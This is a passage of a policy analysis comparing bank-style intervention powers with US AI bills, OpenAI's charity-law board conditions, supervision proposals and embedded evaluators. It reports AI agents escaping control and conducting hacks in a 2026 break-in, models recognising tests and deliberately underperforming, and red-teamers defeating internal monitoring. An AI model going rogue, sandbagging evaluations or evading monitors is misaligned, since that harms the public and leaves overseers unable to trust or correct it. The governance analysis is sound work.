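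Without a binding order for problems short of an emergency, a developer could receive critical reports for years, as Credit Suisse did, until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. Congress could make a modest fix by letting the department turn a verifier's recommendation into an order with a deadline whenever the developer had no good reason for refusing it.

All three drafts also lack management and shareholder measures. The FRONTIER Act requires privately held large developers to disclose anyone who owns 5% or more, but it gives the government no power over those owners. Under the Act, executives could go to prison for defying an order, but a reckless executive who obeyed every order could stay in charge and begin training the next model. The power to dismiss that executive, or to appoint an administrator, would still exist only in banking.

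### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

Both House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. In an August interview, Lieu said he wanted his bill passed in 2026 (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

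Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models. A regulator could enforce a duty to prove reasonable care long before a catastrophe was imminent, so the duty could supply some of the missing powers to intervene early.

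Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September. Newsquawk (2026) relayed an unconfirmed claim by unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. Cruz said in November that he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

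Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they could not override a veto alone. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP lists a required "kill switch" among the leading proposals but found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain.

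## The conditions on OpenAI's board and ownership

None of the three federal drafts would let the government choose or dismiss an AI developer's directors. The nearest American equivalent to such a power came from charity law. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a change in OpenAI's corporate form if it accepted conditions on who controls its board and what its directors may consider. Those conditions are already in force, but their legal basis is OpenAI's origin as a charity, which no other leading developer shares.

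### Why charity law gave two states a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business.

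A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and this charity's main asset was control of OpenAI. The public would lose if the charity gave up that control for too little in return. Ordinary members of the public generally can't sue a charity, but state attorneys general can. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a statute makes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state non-profits.

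The trigger was therefore a corporate transaction, and neither attorney general had to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous. They could have gone to court to block the deal, which OpenAI badly needed, so they were in a strong position to bargain.

### Who appoints whom

After the deal, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must consider other interests besides those of shareholders, and the board normally decides how to weigh them. KPBS (2025) put the foundation's stake at about 26%, worth $130 billion, with Microsoft, employees and other investors owning the rest.

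Investors together own about three-quarters of the company, but only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. The foundation's board can also remove them.

Outsiders would find it hard to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over how directors balance the different interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. The foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so a 2% holding would have cost $10 billion.

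### The conditions and who can enforce them

The fullest list of conditions is in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract between Bonta's office and the non-profit. Several of the conditions resemble the measures that bank supervisors apply to managers and shareholders.

| Condition | Who uses the power | What the attorneys general can do |
|---|---|---|
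| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The foundation's board | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to weaken this right |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require mitigation or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | A committee of the foundation's board | California gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
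| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | The company's directors | Either can go to court if the directors put profit first |
| The company needs the foundation's written consent to sell its material assets, change its mission or issue new shares that vote on directors | The foundation's board | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission |

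Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. None of this lets an attorney general personally dismiss a director or stop a model. If OpenAI broke the California agreement, Bonta would have to take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement sets no fines. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reports that Jennings said she would also sue if necessary. The arrangement therefore works like prior court approval for the states, while the committee could stop a release the same day without going to a judge.

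It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. Its explicit power is to halt the "release" of models or AI systems. It also reviews safety in model development. OpenAI promised it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which could well cover training and internal use, but OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words.

The duty to the mission is the most unusual condition. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors can't reject an expensive safety measure because it would hurt shareholders. But they still decide what the mission requires. They could argue in good faith that humanity benefits from a faster release, and a court would be slow to overrule them. The wording of the mission also matters. The Conversation found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax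 filing, although the agreement refers to the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation.

The 21-day period gives the state time to sue over the change, but no power to veto it. OpenAI has to supply all the material facts before the period begins, and the foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review the change. These terms protect against a rushed deal, but the board can still decide to give up the foundation's special shares.

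### What the committee and the states did in 2026

Some critics expected the foundation to be passive. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is now some evidence against him. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for data had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. In 2025 he had refused to say whether the committee had ever held up a release (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

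The committee's role in the Hugging Face break-in is much harder to establish. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and again in September. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* describe the pauses as the company's decisions, though the committee may have pressed for them in private.

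The committee may not have had enough people to do more. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. In September, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to add a second director who sat only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He appears to be that second director, since he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

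The attorneys general of California and Delaware had arranged to monitor OpenAI closely, but both still issued subpoenas after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the California agreement, senior people from the company meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter and provide timely information about its operations. Bonta announced his subpoena around the end of September, as part of an inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's on 2 November.

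California sued on 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

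If the state is right about the subpoenas, its quarterly meetings with OpenAI can't have been very useful. Bank supervisors can enter a bank and read its files, whereas Bonta's office depended on what OpenAI chose to share.

California is suing both OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to control it for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that could be made against any business. The state wants court-ordered changes, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more.

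Fifteen states with no power over OpenAI's charity also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida, one of the fifteen, also asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported. Charity law gave California and Delaware influence over who runs OpenAI, but it doesn't seem to have given them a faster way to act in the emergency than anyone else had.

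### Developers without a charitable past

Anthropic looks like the best candidate for a similar arrangement. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of its directors. But Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. Anthropic says that the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, and that a large enough majority of shareholders can change them without the trustees' consent. A state therefore could not rely on the trust as a check on the shareholders if nearly all of them wanted to abolish it.

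Google's two founders hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation and now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. None of these companies has an outside body that appoints the board. General consumer law still applies to them, and Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

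A new law could apply most of these conditions to developers that no charity controls. It could require every frontier developer to have a safety committee that can halt a model, and require directors to ignore profit when they decide on safety. Protecting the committee would be the hard part, because a controlling shareholder such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta could replace directors who stopped a release he wanted. It would help to require a regulator's consent before anyone is dismissed from the committee, much as bank supervisors in many countries vet who may join a board.

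### Reviewing foreign owners

The US government already has one strong power over foreign owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the treasury secretary, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller foreign stakes in sensitive technology companies if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. It can require the investor to give up voting rights or accept American directors, and the president can block a deal or force a sale. In 2019 the committee made the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr agree to sell it.

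A review must finish within 45 days and an investigation usually within another 45, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Courts can't review the president's findings, but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that an investor is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

This could matter for AI because developers take a lot of foreign money. SoftBank, a Japanese company, finalised a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in December 2025. But the committee asks whether the foreign owner threatens national security, so it could not act against a careless American owner, or against a foreign one merely because the developer kept losing control of its models. Once the committee has cleared a deal, it can normally reopen the deal only if the parties misled it or broke their promises.

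Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is broader in that it also covers British buyers. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work must get approval first. But ministers can review only acquisitions, so they can't use the Act against an owner who already has control and later becomes reckless.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

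An auditor and a board committee would give developers some of what OpenAI agreed to with the two states. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law, whereas California could sue OpenAI for abolishing its safety committee. The accord might still have some legal force indirectly, because California's case against OpenAI rests partly on allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a developer that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord could face the same claim.

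### Objections to government power over boards

The most serious worry is political control. Pentagon officials could have threatened Anthropic far more effectively in their dispute if they had also had the power to dismiss its directors. The OpenAI agreement has a political side too, since its first condition requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California and its preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. The state also has reasons to go easy on its AI companies. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

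Banking practice includes some safeguards, such as hearings for dismissed executives, time limits on administrators and the right of even small shareholders to sue. These work best when the supervisor is independent of politicians, so the US commerce secretary would be a poor choice to hold such a power.

Investors might also refuse to fund a company whose board the government can replace. Banks raise capital under these conditions, but they get deposit insurance and central bank loans in return, and AI developers don't. OpenAI's case answers the objection better, because SoftBank completed its investment two months after the restructuring, knowing that the foundation would appoint the directors and that they could not consider profit in safety decisions. Investors seem willing to accept strict rules if they know them beforehand. They would probably be less willing to accept a forced share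 issue or suspended votes. A dividend ban would have little effect on a young company that is still raising money.

The risk of losing staff is harder to address. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not keep him out. A bank that loses many of its executives still owns its loans, but an AI developer whose researchers all resign loses much of its value, and the researchers may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

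That is a reason to prefer narrower measures to dismissing the chief executive. A law could make a named manager answerable for model security or testing, as Britain does in banking, or let a regulator appoint an administrator to work alongside the board, as the EU does. In July 2026, OpenAI could have been required to get an administrator's consent before restarting a dangerous test. That would have threatened far fewer jobs than replacing the chief executive, and the administrator could have had full-time staff, which the safety committee apparently did not.

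## Proposals for continuous supervision of AI developers

The American bills would let an official or a judge halt a dangerous model but would give the government little role in the months before that. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would report regularly on developers but could only recommend changes. Several researchers propose supervisors who would monitor a developer from the inside, as bank supervisors do with banks. As of December 2026, none of these proposals has been introduced as a bill. The closest existing practice is a handful of private agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators examine their work.

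### Learning first and deciding later

Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and monitor how the company uses its own models.

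His main argument is that nobody knows enough yet to write good detailed rules. AI changes quickly, so a rule that fits today's models may be irrelevant to next year's. A supervisor can build up expertise first and intervene when a problem arises. Until then, it might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If a serious risk appeared, it could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. It could also stagger a release, so that institutions the public depends on had time to prepare for a new capability.

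*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, argues that occasional inspections would not be enough. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally to build the next one. A supervisor who visits only at release would miss them. The essay suggests that supervisors start by auditing how the company manages risk and investigate further when something looks wrong, for example by trying to repeat a surprising test result. They would want whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, such as logs of the models' actions and written reasoning.

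Wills acknowledges that supervisors can be captured by the companies they oversee, block useful products through overzealousness, or use their discretion so arbitrarily that companies don't know how to comply. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his essay, concedes that supervisors sometimes hold real power with limited accountability. Wills would therefore use supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

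He proposes that the supervisor concentrate on the most capable developers and the most serious risks, and protect its files from hackers. He also suggests attracting experts with the chance to make important decisions, since the supervisor probably can't match developers' salaries.

These measures are sensible, but they do little to stop an expert, honest supervisor from waiting too long out of timidity, as American bank examiners often did even though they already had discretion to act. Wills's proposal would supply the lower tiers of an intervention ladder, but it includes no triggers that would oblige a supervisor to act, so those would have to come from elsewhere.

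### Regulating the company instead of the model

Coverage under the FRONTIER Act and the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should depend on the company instead.

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was small but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it spent more computing power on working through each question. It would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to define. It could include the computing power used to generate training data or to run a failed experiment, and a developer near the threshold would prefer the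 definition that kept it out. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because a developer could stay unregulated by not looking for the behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's higher size classes, this threshold would cover a company with huge spending and no revenue. Banking law already has tests for common control that could be used if a company split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid coverage, and so few firms spend this much that the split would be obvious.

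Rules for the whole company can also deal with dangers that don't belong to any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its own safety procedures. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one was a very capable agent and the other was weak but had the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Company-wide rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or an independent auditor for especially risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer these as possibilities and don't endorse them.

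An intervention ladder that includes management measures needs rules of this kind. A regulator can recall a model, but it needs a finding about how the company is run before it can dismiss an executive or appoint an administrator. It has no basis for such a finding if all the duties in the law are about models, which is roughly the European Commission's position under the AI Act. The law could still use a computing threshold to decide which companies to cover, as long as training one very large model brought the whole company under supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a reasonable intermediate step.

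They admit their approach has a problem they can't solve. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies far below $1 billion will have them, and no supervisor could closely follow thousands of developers.

### Assigning someone to respond to a warning

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a way to handle warnings and a set of numerical triggers. Macro-prudential regulation, a term from banking, means monitoring risks that build up across a whole industry instead of checking one firm at a time. In AI, one such risk would be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Mehta's scheme covers internal use only, and it would start as a voluntary pilot that legislators could later make compulsory.

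A warning would go through three steps:

1. A "finder", such as an employee, a contractor or a government tester, reports a problem in a standard format. It may be a dangerous capability, a sign that a model is escaping control, a security breach, or a hidden flaw in the model's behaviour such as a backdoor.
2. A government coordinator ranks the report by severity and checks whether other developers have the same problem.
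3. The coordinator sends it to a standing group of specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has a response ready, such as isolating a model from the network or revoking someone's access. The most extreme cases go to the National Security Council.

In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. He acknowledges that neither can currently require developers to report anything. The scheme's main attraction is that someone would already be responsible for responding when a warning arrives. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank both received many warnings, but nobody was required to follow them with orders.

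### Three scores and a worked example

Mehta would then score each model in three ways.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. Autonomy is scored relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and reach relative to the most widely deployed one.

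Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1.0 for someone who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for someone who can retrain it, 0.4 for someone with a large allowance of ordinary queries, and 0.2 for someone with ordinary access.

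The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for it.

Mehta's example is "Model X", a research agent that about 400 employees use inside a large developer. Its training used 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is probably 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, and its reach is probably 0.15 but could be 0.25. The best estimate of its ECAR is therefore 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta would use the highest plausible values, which give 6.4 × 10^25, to penalize developers for being vague.

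The testing hours work out as follows.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X is in the top ECAR tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. A model in that tier should have at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a robustness score of 0.75, but Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. Until an independent audit is done, the developer must therefore restrict the model's network access and stop it writing to the software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The developer can't give the model more users or tools, and must arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier.

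All the numbers in this example are invented, including the thresholds. In a real case, the developer could measure its computing power and the testers could count their hours, but autonomy, reach and the weights would be matters of judgment. The robustness score would depend on a set of tests that the paper doesn't specify. Mehta works out the response for only this one combination of scores. He lists the kinds of restriction that milder or more severe cases might bring, but doesn't say which restrictions would apply to which cases.

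The testing score creates a good incentive for developers in a hurry to let in outside testers. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours of testing. The developer's own team would have to work about 1,370 hours to supply them, while fully independent testers with full access would need only 412.

A more serious problem with the ECAR formula is that it measures autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve. Its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10^25, and the model would drop out of the top tier without becoming any safer. A fixed scale for autonomy would prevent this. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry, but developers shouldn't face lighter supervision because a competitor was reckless.

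The proposal includes some protection against sudden changes. Controls could tighten at once if a model crossed a preset threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were growing unusually fast, and relax when growth slowed. Developers whose failure would do the most damage would face stricter requirements regardless of their models' scores.

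### A stop agreed by contract

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer could give an outsider the power to stop it by contract, before any legislature acts. A team with the same access as employees would work inside the company, paid for by a fund to which all participating developers contribute. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If that failed, someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed environment.

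Banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread about them, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. The banks had agreed to this among themselves, and statutory supervision later replaced the arrangement.

As a trigger for intervention, the paper also suggests that each developer publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to review it. The developer would also announce in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the two durations don't show whether a model is safe, but a growing backlog of unfinished reviews would be easy to see. This resembles the idea of turning a bank examiner's finding into a formal order if it stays unresolved too long.

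Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that it "binds least when it matters most". A developer that stood to lose years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. A company that signed alone would also fall behind its competitors, so the stops should take effect only once enough developers have joined. In the long run, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a law with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. For now, they ask developers only to publish who can stop what, the two durations and the rule for finishing checks.

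The four authors hope that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers will refuse to deal with developers who reject supervision. That might work on a company that rents its computing power, but less well on Google, which has its own data centres. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

### What the embedded evaluators have been allowed to do

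Outsiders had already seen some confidential material before the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, an internal review of it and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

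Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the company also encouraged employees to share information with them. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out their terms. The table shows the main arrangements at both companies.

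| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
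| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

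Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. OpenAI has agreed to similar terms for Apollo, allowing it to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

None of these terms lets an evaluator delay a training run or a release. thezvi also points out that OpenAI's evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and aren't checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He concludes that the agreements are useful but don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than that pledge.

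The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

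Conversations with staff may be the easiest source of information to lose. By October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may now be afraid to talk. A supervision law would have to protect people who speak to a supervisor, because a private agreement with an evaluator may not protect them.

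### Finding enough supervisors

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working on each of the eight largest American bank groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI, so supervising them with teams of the same size would take 75 to 200 people.

Continuous supervision would be affordable. If each supervisor cost $1 million a year, far more than governments usually pay, a team of 20 would cost $20 million. That is 2% of the research budget of the smallest developer above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. A levy on developers could cover it, as fees cover supervision in banking.

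Finding the people is harder. METR has six people at Anthropic and is also one of the four organisations working at OpenAI. Supervisors would need to understand the newest models, and many people who do either work for a developer or could easily get a job at one. Mehta, and Rosenbacke and colleagues, both want a waiting period before a supervisor can join a developer. This would reduce the temptation to be lenient with a future employer but would also deter recruits. A higher salary during the waiting period might be worth the expense.

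Even a large team of supervisors would depend on the developer to sort and explain its information. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging accounts so that supervisors can read the conversations later, but staff can still talk in person without leaving a record.

### Whether the scores would mean anything

Bank capital is an imperfect measure, but accountants at least agree on roughly what it is. Mehta admits that a sceptic could call his scores "estimates layered on estimates" that offer false assurance. He replies that pilot exercises would test and correct them. That is a fair plan for a pilot, but not yet a basis for compulsory orders.

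Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, so a reassuring score might show only that the model recognised the test. A developer that has seen a test can also prepare a model for it, but evaluators can keep their questions secret. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a method in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

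A company's monitoring systems aren't a reliable gauge either. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. If the number of alerts triggered a ladder, a developer with poor monitoring would look safer than one with good monitoring.

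Rough scores can still be useful for the mildest interventions, where a mistake does little harm. If a wrong score leads to unnecessary testing, the developer loses some time and money, but a mistaken order to replace the chief executive could wreck the company. A low testing score might therefore automatically require more tests and a written plan. A supervisor would need stronger evidence to restrict a model. Management measures could rest on facts that are easier to prove in court, such as a refusal to give access, a missed deadline or a broken safety commitment.

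## The powers compared, and tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The table compares the powers described so far, with the legal status of each as of December 2026.

| Regime or draft | Trigger | Information powers | Operational restrictions | Management measures | Shareholder measures | Court role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prompt corrective action (law) | Capital ratios | Bank examinations | Limits on growth, then bans on activities | Dismissals, new board election | Dividend limits, forced share issue | No prior approval |
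| EU bank rules (law) | Actual or likely breach, deterioration, serious irregularities | Bank examinations, data for resolution | Changes to business or structure, use of the recovery plan | Removal of directors, temporary administrator | Power to call a shareholders' meeting; dividend limits under other rules | Later review |
| Swiss bank rules (law) | Supervisor's judgment | Inspections | Limits on new business and size | Loss of recognised fitness, which FINMA hardly used | Higher capital requirements | Bank can challenge formal rulings |
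| UK bank rules (law) | Supervisor's judgment | More reporting as risk rises | Bans on new business or moving assets | Approval and fining of senior managers | Pressure to limit dividends | Later review; tribunal can suspend |
| EU AI Act (law) | Need for information, then concern about systemic risk | Documents, weights, code, evaluations | Mitigation, restriction, recall | None | None | Later review |
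| US export-control letter (order, now lifted) | Possible foreign military use | None | Licence for any foreign access | None | None | No prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Halt to development, release or internal use | None | Disclosure of owners only | Review after the final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already happened | Incident reports, inspections | Anything from slowing a model to shutdown | None | None | Later review |
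| Anthropic's draft (unpublished bill) | Imminent risk from a short list of causes | Reports from outside evaluators | Suspension | None | None | Prior approval |
| OpenAI's conditions (agreements in force) | None fixed | Quarterly meetings with California | Safety committee can halt a release | Foundation appoints and removes directors | Investors have no vote on the board | States must sue |

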